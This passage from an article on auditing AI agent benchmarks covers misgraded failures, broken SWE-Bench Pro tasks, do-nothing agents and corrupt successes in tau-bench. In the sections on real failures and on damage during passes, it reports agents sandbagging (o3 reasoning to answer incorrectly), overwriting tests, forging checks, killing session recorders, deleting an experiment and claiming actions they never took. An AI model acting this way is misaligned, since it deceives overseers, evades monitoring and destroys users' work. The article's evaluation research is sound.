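The overall interval also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the final labels are right, but the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 trajectories that all four reviewed, the share they judged to be misgraded ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. This set was harder than the full sample because it contained every disagreement between the models, but the range is still about as wide as the interval. The verdicts also depended on the evidence reviewers saw. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 grader errors instead of 14, while Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts and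 detected 6 errors instead of 10. An audit based on text logs alone would probably have reported fewer false failures.

Dong and colleagues diagnosed only the 122 failures they judged genuine, attributing each to the earliest mistake that made the episode fail. Problems with checking results and noticing feedback caused 39.3% of them. In one WorkArena episode, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Planning problems caused another 35.2%. Clicking in the wrong place, misusing a tool and losing track of earlier information together caused only 13.9%, so a developer who worked only on click accuracy would have missed most of the causes. These diagnoses are less certain than the verdicts on whether a failure was genuine, because the two models agreed only moderately on the causes.

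The audit sampled only trajectories recorded as failures, so it can't measure false successes or show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. Suppose the refund desk had the same error rates as the audited sample. About three of its 29 failures would be grader errors and one would be a broken case, so the corrected score would be 74 of 99, or about 75%. But if four of the 71 recorded passes were false successes, the score would fall back to 70 of 99, or about 71%, which matches the uncorrected score, so correcting only the failures can make a score less accurate.

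### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI has twice withdrawn its support from a coding benchmark after examining the tasks. In February 2026, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious defects in the tests or the description. That rate applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. The audit found about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI didn't review.

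At that time, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that typically require longer work. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to each task's repository then investigated the flagged tasks repeatedly before a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

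Three of the four kinds of defect can cause false failures. Some tests required a particular implementation that the task statement didn't specify. Some task statements left out a requirement that the tests enforced and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Other statements pointed the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradicted the tests. The fourth kind, tests that covered too little of the requested feature, let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the pipeline's review.

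An agent can pass a broken task, so a broken task doesn't always produce a false failure. An agent that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 19.7%, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, the agent may have guessed the unstated detail, worked it out from the repository, or remembered the original fix from its training data.

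Dan and colleagues released their repaired version in October 2026. They work at Reflection AI and at Scale AI, which published the original benchmark. They cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the defects that automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

One repaired task required listing the applications installed on a Mac. The original statement required agents to preserve names exactly as returned, so they reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Every earlier configuration had failed this task. After the engineers added the missing rule to the statement, all five systems tested on it succeeded. Because the hidden test hadn't changed, this is strong evidence that the earlier failures were false. Across the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642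 tasks.

Other reviewers of the same 731 tasks got different counts. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for software tests, reused tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and first had a model rate the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100. It reports that 461 tasks reached the required 80 points.

| Review | Tasks affected, of 731 | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, pipeline | 200 (27%) | A researcher judged the task broken after the agents' investigation |
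| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Human reviewers judged the task broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 (35%) | Two models agreed that the tests could reject a correct fix |
| *SWEPatchTest* | 270 (37%) | A model rated the tests below 80 out of 100 |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | The team changed the task's own files or removed the task |

The last count is the highest mainly because it includes 228 tasks where the repair only changed the grading setup or added a missing fact about the environment. Many of those repairs, such as running fewer irrelevant tests, may never have changed a verdict. OpenAI's counts are probably too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. All of these reviews found that defects are common, but a figure such as "30% broken" means little without the rule used to count a task as broken.

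Researchers who repair benchmarks also disagree about what to change. Dan and colleagues corrected task statements but never loosened a hidden test to fit a statement, because a weaker test measures something different. They removed a task if its defect lay in the tests. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests instead. They worked with the older SWE-bench Verified, where their two models had flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. They collected 2,186 patches that the 30 best public submissions had produced for the flagged tasks and that had failed only the tests specific to the requested fix. After Claude Opus 5.5 removed the test requirements that the task statements had left open, 61% of the patches passed.

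Some of that 61% may still have been real failures, since loosening any test will let more patches through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few of the patches for each, and in four of the five, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. They therefore treat the gains on flagged tasks as an upper limit on false failures. Their experiment supports the view that strict tests reject a good deal of correct work, but it also shows that loosening tests can turn real failures into false successes.

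### The regrading of CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind HAL, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that a model had solved it. According to Kapoor, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, especially after a few grading errors were corrected. Kapoor's team checked the results for three days and accepted them. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, confirms that the corrections came from manual scoring.

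The harness and the grader had both kept Claude Opus 4.5's score down. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with the benchmark team's original harness, and its page for *Claude Code* lists 77.78% for the same model, so changing the harness raised the score by about 36 percentage points. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes a further 17% underestimate to a grader that accepted too narrow a range of numerical results. If that means 17 percentage points on top of the 77.78%, the regraded score was about 95%.

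Only the grading errors were false failures. The agent that combined Opus 4.5 with the original harness did fail most of the tasks, so a score of 42% was roughly fair for that agent but misleading as a measure of the model. Further problems with the benchmark appeared once agents were strong enough to reach them, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

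### Real failures that don't show inability

An agent may also fail a task that it could have done. Kirgis and colleagues mention models that refuse outright and models that stop engaging without explanation. Benchmarks score both as failures. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and reasoned that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

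A model might also underperform on purpose without disclosing it, and its monitors might not notice. All of these would be genuine failures, because the agent's own conduct causes them. How to use them depends on the claim being tested. A shop that wants to know how many refunds an agent will settle should count a refusal as a failure, since the customer is left waiting whether the agent was unwilling or unable. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is able to do something dangerous shouldn't be reassured by a refusal, because someone else might get the model to comply by rephrasing the request or retraining it.

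An open refusal is easy to find in a trajectory, but covert underperformance may look like ordinary incompetence in any single episode, so evaluators need to compare the agent's behavior across episodes. They can give it matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, or check whether it fails at steps that it usually completes. If the agent does worse on one of the matched tasks, its failures partly reflect the stated purpose, but the difference doesn't identify the motive. If it does equally well on both, it may still be underperforming on both.

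### What reading the logs adds

Most of these checks depend on log analysis, which Kirgis and colleagues define as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. El Filali and Bedar consider reading logs manually the most important activity in evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues turn log analysis into a procedure with four principles. Evaluators first decide which inference they want to test, such as whether a low score reflects low ability. Then they confirm that the logs contain the information needed to test it, including the full instructions. They write a rubric for labeling the episodes and compare its labels with human judgements on episodes they didn't use to write it. Finally, they work out how the labels relate to passes and fails.

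The researchers applied this to the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. When the answer key is wrong, a strong agent can fail by following the policy while a weak one passes by doing nothing. Model judges then read the instructions, the trajectory and the expected answer without seeing the recorded verdict, and the researchers checked each suspected task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The expected answer contradicted the policy in nine tasks, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in the other eight.

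Without those 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models, their chance of succeeding five times in a row, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would roughly double the score, whether those tasks were faulty or merely hard, so the case for the higher figure depends on the manual checks. Kirgis and colleagues learned after finishing their analysis that another team had independently found many of the same errors, which supports those checks.

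Logs also show differences between failures that get the same score. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project's history. Both score zero, but only the second has done damage, which a company would want to know about before deploying the agent.

One objection to large-scale log analysis is that it needs model judges, which make mistakes and must themselves be evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a trajectory for one specified behavior is much easier than carrying out a long task. That seems right for simple behaviors, such as repeated clicks on an unchanged screen, but it is less convincing for judgements about whether a result is acceptable. On the hard cases in the computer-use audit, the models agreed with the human groups only slightly more often than they would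 by chance. Model judges are useful for deciding which episodes people should read, but they can't yet replace that reading.

### The same rules for every agent

Developers have a reason to investigate their own agent's failures more thoroughly than a rival's. Even if each excuse is correct, the comparison can still be biased. In the experiment with loosened tests, each of the 30 submissions would have gained between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. A developer who regraded only its own submission would have gained at least 6.6 percentage points relative to every other submission.

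OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro drew suspicion because of its timing. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a repost on a Chinese news portal, noted that OpenAI retracted its support for the benchmark just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken OpenAI. It quoted commenters who accused the company of changing the exam because it couldn't bear to lose. The timing doesn't make the findings wrong, and the later reviews also found widespread defects. But a company that decides when to audit a benchmark can choose a moment that suits it, even if it carries out the audit fairly.

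Bias can also enter without such a motive. In one of their two audits, Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by studying failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This method was less likely to catch a defect that affected only other companies' models. Their other audit compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, without looking at any agent's results. Most of the flags came from that second audit, which makes a large bias toward the two models less likely.

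The best protection is a blind audit in which the evaluators write down what counts as a false failure before they open any trajectories. They draw the same number of episodes from every agent, mix passes with fails, and remove the agents' names and the recorded verdicts. At least two reviewers label each episode independently. Blinding will be imperfect because reviewers can recognize a model by its style, but it makes deliberate favoritism harder. Including passes also prevents reviewers from assuming that the agent must have failed, as they could in the computer-use audit.

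If a task is broken, the evaluators should remove it for every agent, including those that passed it. If the grader was wrong, they should rerun the corrected grader on every agent's saved work, not only on the episode that exposed the error. They should also publish the label for each task. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI released its finding on SWE-Bench Pro without the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check which tasks OpenAI called broken or recalculate each model's score without them.

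## Checking whether a recorded success is real

The refund desk's 71 recorded passes should be checked as carefully as its 29 failures, but engineers are less likely to check them because a pass gives them nothing to fix. Errors among the passes also matter more as agents improve. At a 90% pass rate, the score is nine percentage points too high if one in ten recorded passes is false, but only one point too low if one in ten recorded failures is false.

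### An agent that does nothing

In the easiest test, evaluators write a script that ends every episode immediately, run it through the benchmark in place of a model, and see which tasks it passes. At the refund desk, the script would score 12% by passing the twelve cases in which the policy forbids a refund. Evaluators can tell that all of these passes are false successes without reading any trajectories.

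Zhu and colleagues used this test in a wider study of benchmark flaws. They reviewed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won awards at academic conferences, and turned what they learned into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and designed experiments to confirm the problems it exposed. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

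The do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. As in the refund desk's twelve cases, many of these tasks involve a customer who asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Only 6% of the retail tasks had this flaw.

On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard page from Princeton's HAL, 13 of the 26 listed results are below the 38% that an idle agent scores. The best result is 56%, or 28 of the 50 tasks. If those 28 include all 19 tasks that an idle agent passes, the best agent completed only nine of the other 31. It may have completed more, but we can't tell from the score alone.

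Evaluators can write other trivial agents just as easily. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tried such an agent on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The grader checked the submission's format and the agent's own report of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones.

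| Benchmark | What the trivial agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Nothing | Passes 38% of tasks |
| τ-bench, retail | Nothing | Passes 6% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Overwrites the hidden tests with one that always passes | Can score 100% |
| ComtradeBench | Submits no records, with a tidy report | Scores 0.648 out of 1 |
| ComtradeBench | Submits invented records, with a tidy report | Scores 0.987, the same as correct records |

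Evaluators should try both an empty submission and an invented one, because a benchmark could give the empty one zero and still accept invented records. Agents also find shortcuts that nobody scripted. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks and found agents earning credit without the ability the task was meant to test, for example by submitting a published solution.

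### What has been repaired

Benchmark maintainers have since fixed many of these flaws. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. Its grader had detected one kind of attack by searching the database log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This flaw had inflated the results by about 33 percentage points.

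In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) published a version of τ-bench with corrected answer keys and clearer tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, later adopted fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others in a new release, τ³-Bench. HAL's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* instead lists results for 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with errors like the ones Kirgis and colleagues found.

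Correcting an answer key doesn't always stop an idle agent from passing, and it can even let one pass a task it used to fail. In one airline task, the original key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. The corrected key in Cuadron and colleagues' version therefore requires the agent only to look up the customer. If a grader compares only the databases, an idle agent now passes. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that an empty trajectory still passed five of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

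Benchmarks need some tasks that end in a refusal, because a good agent has to know when to refuse. For these tasks, the grader can look for signs that the agent did the work. In a conference talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu contrasted an agent that does nothing with one that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and declines the request. A grader could require both the lookup and the refusal. Until graders check for this, evaluators can publish the do-nothing agent's score next to the other agents' scores, which takes almost no extra work.

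### Would the project's maintainers accept the patch?

A grader can accept incorrect work, and running a do-nothing agent can't reveal this. In coding benchmarks, it usually happens because the tests miss part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect patches. Adding tests changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard. But extra tests still check only what their writers thought of, and they rarely check code quality.

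In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents had written 296 of these patches for 95 issues, and 265 of the 296 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

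Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

After this adjustment, the automated pass rates were still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, on average across five models. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, which is closer to what an agent's owner would have experienced with these four reviewers. The adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people because it accounts for how often the same reviewers reject human work.

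Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were rejected for code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap stayed about the same, so minor style objections are unlikely to explain all of it.

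METR thought that better prompting could fix many of the problems with the agents' patches. The study compared patches that agents wrote in one attempt, without feedback, with the final versions of human patches that projects had accepted. METR did not claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable patches, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

The study has other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, may have recognized some of the old human patches, and came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of unacceptable patches could be quite different for current models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result largely disappeared when METR included only the best model at each point in time.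 Reviewing a single patch also can't show whether the code will cause problems when the project is changed later.

### Customer-service runs that broke the rules

A maintainer can judge a patch without knowing how the agent wrote it. But in customer service, much of the work is the conversation, and a database comparison misses most of it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) regraded three models' τ-bench runs with six additional checks. The table gives an example of how an agent at the refund desk could fail each check.

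| Check | What it requires | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules | It refunds a purchase without a required approval |
| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules are accurate | It says returns close after 14 days, but the limit is 30 |
| Execution consistency | It did what it claims to have done | It says it has alerted the warehouse, but it hasn't |
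| Data faithfulness | It reports the retrieved data accurately | It quotes a price that isn't in the database |
| Intent adherence | It respects the customer's stated wishes | It keeps offering an exchange the customer has declined |
| Question fulfillment | It answers direct questions or explains why it can't | It never says when the money will arrive |

A run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark's own grader and all six checks. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. Cao and colleagues call these "corrupt successes".

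| Model | Retail, recorded | Retail, after checks | Airline, recorded | Airline, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The additional checks reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the retail tasks. The models' violations also differed. Mistral often invented prices or flight details, while Kimi mostly misstated or broke the policy. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to do it but never made the tool call.

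These figures depend heavily on a model judge. GPT-5 judged whether each run met the six requirements, using the policy, the expected answer and the full transcript. Human reviewers checked a random sample of 150 of its error reports and confirmed 89%. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and agreed with 94% to 95% of those verdicts, depending on the agent. Most of the violations therefore seem to be real.

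But the checks covered only violations that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed, and the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. This matters particularly for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the best result. The human reviewers found that the violations it reported were about equally accurate for all three models, but it could still have missed more of its own violations than of the others'. Using a second judge from another company could test that.

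Failing a run for any single violation is strict, because an agent that misstates a minor rule gets the same result as one that issues a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. The benchmark itself also caused a few accidental passes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

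### Damage on the way to a pass

The most serious violations may be unrelated to the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories from programming, computer-use and science benchmarks. Their safety audit of every run, including the successful ones, found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk.

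In one run, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the build. The benchmark counted the task as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording the agent's session and also passed. Some agents faked their results, for example by writing a placeholder solution or forging a successful check. This happened mostly in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose it.

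Unsafe actions were rare, with the 65 cases affecting at most 2.6% of runs. That count is uncertain because the two judge models disagreed more about unsafe actions than about other labels. But a small change in the pass rate wouldn't show how serious it is for an agent to delete an experiment. An evaluator should report such cases separately, along with the number of runs examined and what the agent destroyed.

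A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Reading only the end of a trajectory isn't enough either, because the final step looked correct on its own in 84% of the failed programming and computer-use runs.

Rahman and colleagues also built a benchmark called TRAVERSE to test how well models can find mistakes in trajectories. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Six leading models then tried to identify the same step. At best, a model found it in 27% of the failed programming runs and 32% of the failed computer-use runs.

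This standard is strict, since a judge that is off by one step gets no credit. The task also differs from that of the customer-service judge, which had a written policy and six specific requirements to check, so the two results are compatible. Model judges seem more useful for checking a particular rule than for finding whatever went wrong in a long run. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the human labels did better than the large ones, which suggests judges will improve if people provide good examples.

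### Three kinds of false success

A grader may record a pass even when an agent fails to do the task, does it badly, or causes damage while doing it.

| What happened | At the refund desk | In the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The agent closes a request without reading it | A patch doesn't fix the reported bug |
| Done badly | It pays the right refund but misstates the return policy | A patch works but ignores the project's conventions |
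| Done with damage | It pays the right refund but merges two customers' accounts | A build succeeds after the agent deletes an experiment |

Reports should count false passes, badly done tasks and irreversible damage separately because they support different conclusions. If many passes are for tasks the agent didn't do, the score exaggerates its ability. If the agent did most of the tasks badly, it may still be useful to someone who has time to review and correct its work. Review won't help much with irreversible damage, so the owner needs to prevent it by limiting what the agent can access or requiring approval for risky actions.

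The second category raises a question of fairness. A coding agent that has to make hidden tests pass may write different code from one that knows a maintainer will review it. Rejecting the first agent's patch for poor style holds it to a standard nobody gave it. The owner might reply that the code is bad regardless of what the agent knew when it wrote it.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. METR's results support the claim that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. They don't show how many acceptable patches the same agents could write if someone explained the maintainers' standards and let them revise. Evaluators would have to rerun the agents under those conditions to find out.

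Checking a recorded success, like checking a recorded failure, means asking whether the agent could have known the requirement. In the customer-service study, the agents had the policy in their instructions, so it was fair to penalize them for breaking it. An agent also shouldn't need a written rule against deleting someone's only copy of an experiment. Coding conventions are a less clear case, because an agent can learn some from the existing code, but only the maintainers know others.

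When evaluators want to enforce an unstated requirement, the fairest approach is to state it and run the task again. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, did this while repairing Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its grader failed any agent that changed the database file. The instructions hadn't mentioned this restriction, so they added it. If a new run is too expensive, evaluators can publish the stricter result under a separate name and leave the original score in place.

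### Correcting a score for both kinds of error

Once evaluators have audited samples of both passes and fails, they can estimate how often the agent really succeeded. Let *s* be the recorded pass rate, *a* the share of passes that are false, and *b* the share of fails that are false. Then

true rate = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

The first term counts real passes, and the second adds tasks the agent accomplished but the grader rejected. Evaluators should remove broken tasks before using the formula, because an agent that failed an impossible task didn't accomplish it.

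Suppose two agents attempt the same benchmark, and an audit finds more false successes for the first agent than for the second.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pass rate, *s* | 60% | 55% |
| False share of passes, *a* | 30% | 10% |
| False share of fails, *b* | 15% | 15% |
| Real passes, *s*(1 − *a*) | 42% | 49.5% |
| Wrongly recorded fails, (1 − *s*)*b* | 6% | 6.75% |
| True rate | 48% | 56% |

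The first agent is five points ahead on the recorded scores but eight points behind after the correction. Correcting only the failures would not have revealed this reversal, because it raises both scores by about the same amount.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out, as they could at the refund desk, so the total can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong. Those wrong verdicts matter to anyone who uses them to diagnose or train the agent.

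The value of *a* depends on which kinds of false success the evaluators count. The first agent has 18 false successes in 100 tasks. Suppose it didn't do the task in six of them, did it badly in nine and caused damage in three. If the claim is only that the agent did the tasks, just the first six count, so *a* is 10% and the true rate is 60%. If the claim is that the owner would accept the results, all 18 count, so *a* is 30% and the true rate is 48%. A report can include both sets of figures if it labels each clearly.

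The same standard has to apply to passes and fails. An evaluator who rejects passing patches for poor style must also ask whether a maintainer would accept some of the failing ones. METR checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Cao and colleagues removed successes but restored no failures, which amounts to setting *b* to zero. If τ-bench's grader rejected some good runs, their corrected scores are too low.

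Small audits leave much uncertainty about the true success rate. Suppose the evaluators in the example reviewed 50 passes from each agent and found 15 false ones for the first and 5 for the second. With *b* fixed at 15%, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 40% to 55% for the first agent and from 50% to 59% for the second. The intervals overlap, so the reversal would be likely but not certain. Evaluators who expect a close comparison should audit more passes and choose them at random instead of picking the suspicious ones.

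Error rates from a published audit are not a safe substitute for this work, because they come from particular tasks, graders, agents and standards. In the computer-use audit, about 15% of recorded failures were wrong, and METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Applying METR's 50% to the first agent above would lower the estimate of its true rate from 48% to 36%, even though a preference for tidy code may be irrelevant to that agent's benchmark.

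Applying one agent's false-success rate to another is risky, even on the same benchmark. On τ-bench's retail tasks, about 27% of GPT-5's successes failed the additional checks, compared with 76% of Mistral's. If evaluators had audited only Mistral and used its rate for GPT-5, they would have cut GPT-5's score from 79% to 19% instead of to 58%.

Repairing a grader also has uneven effects. Buchanan and colleagues changed 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. Most of the repairs raised scores, but on one task, where the old grader had accepted wrong outputs, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Some agents moved by as many as three places in the ranking, and the two weakest scored lower on the repaired version. Applying the average change to every agent would have wrongly raised those two agents' scores.

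## Comparing agents when test conditions go unreported

An error that shifts two agents' scores by the same number of points doesn't change the gap between them. A comparison is distorted when the agents ran under different conditions that affected their scores, as with the refund agent whose harness reminded it of the policy before every payment. If the difference goes unreported, the result is omitted-variable bias.

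### How an unreported condition changes the gap

Let *c* be the amount of some test condition that an agent had, such as gigabytes of memory or the share of its episodes that reached the grader. Let *β* be the change in score that one more unit of *c* causes. The true gap is the one the two agents would show if both had the same *c*. Then

observed gap = true gap + *β*(*c*₁ − *c*₂)

The last term is the bias. Suppose the refund desk's engineers compare two agents that would each pass 60% of the cases if the grader scored every episode. The grader runs only when an agent calls the tool that ends the episode, and the software records every ungraded episode as a fail. The first agent nearly always calls the tool, but the second often says goodbye to the customer and stops without calling it.

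| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with every episode graded | 60% | 60% |
| Share of episodes graded | 95% | 55% |
| Recorded pass rate | 57% | 33% |

The true gap is zero, but the first agent leads by 24 points. Reaching the grader raises an episode's expected score from 0 to 0.60, so *β* is 0.60 and the bias is 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.24. This assumes that the graded episodes are no easier than the others. With 100,000 cases, the gap would still be about 24 points, and its narrow confidence interval would make it look more trustworthy.

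An unreported condition doesn't bias the comparison if it has no effect on scores or if it was the same for both agents. Evaluators can make some conditions roughly equal by alternating the agents' episodes on the same machines, so that slow hours and overloaded servers affect both. The effects of several unreported conditions can also cancel out, but only by chance.

The direction of the bias is often predictable even if its size isn't. A condition that raises scores favors the agent that had more of it. If memory raises scores, for example, an agent with more memory may owe some of its lead to that memory. An agent that leads despite having less memory probably has a larger true lead than the scores show, so the ranking can stand.

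The formula uses a single *β* for both agents. If a condition helps one agent more than the other, the true gap between them depends on which condition the evaluators choose for both. This often matters when they choose a harness.

### A 13-point gap that came from the grader

A comparison much like the invented one appeared on the HAL leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced HAL, presents its shared evaluation software as a way to eliminate common bugs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) re-analyzed parts of HAL and of τ²-bench, a later customer-service benchmark from Sierra, using published records without running any agents.

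HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which is specific to the benchmark, and the Generalist, which is HAL's general-purpose harness. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

τ-bench's grader runs only when an episode formally ends. Either the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before any such signal, so the grader never ran and the software stored a zero. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The first check on any recorded failure, whether the grader actually ran, would have exposed the problem.

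Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the original environment and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded episodes. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the overall result became a tie.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
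| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

If the 51% also holds for these 41 tasks, about 27% of the Generalist's ungraded episodes were passes. Multiplying that by the 47-point difference in grading gives a bias of about 12 points, nearly the whole published gap. Readers couldn't have worked this out from the graded share alone. Dividing 0.30 by 0.51 gives 0.59, which is far too high because the ungraded episodes passed less often than the graded ones.

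Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks, so some of the new passes may be false successes, although Tool-Calling was scored under the same rule. On tasks that require changing the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passing episodes contained the required change.

Many of HAL's reported costs were also wrong. Its logging software often recorded one model call twice, once in a wrapper library and once in the provider's own software, and HAL counted both records. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, *TAU-bench Airline* lists a cost of $149.98 for a run of Claude Opus 4.1 that cost $74.99. Because only some runs were doubled, the cheaper of two agents can look more expensive.

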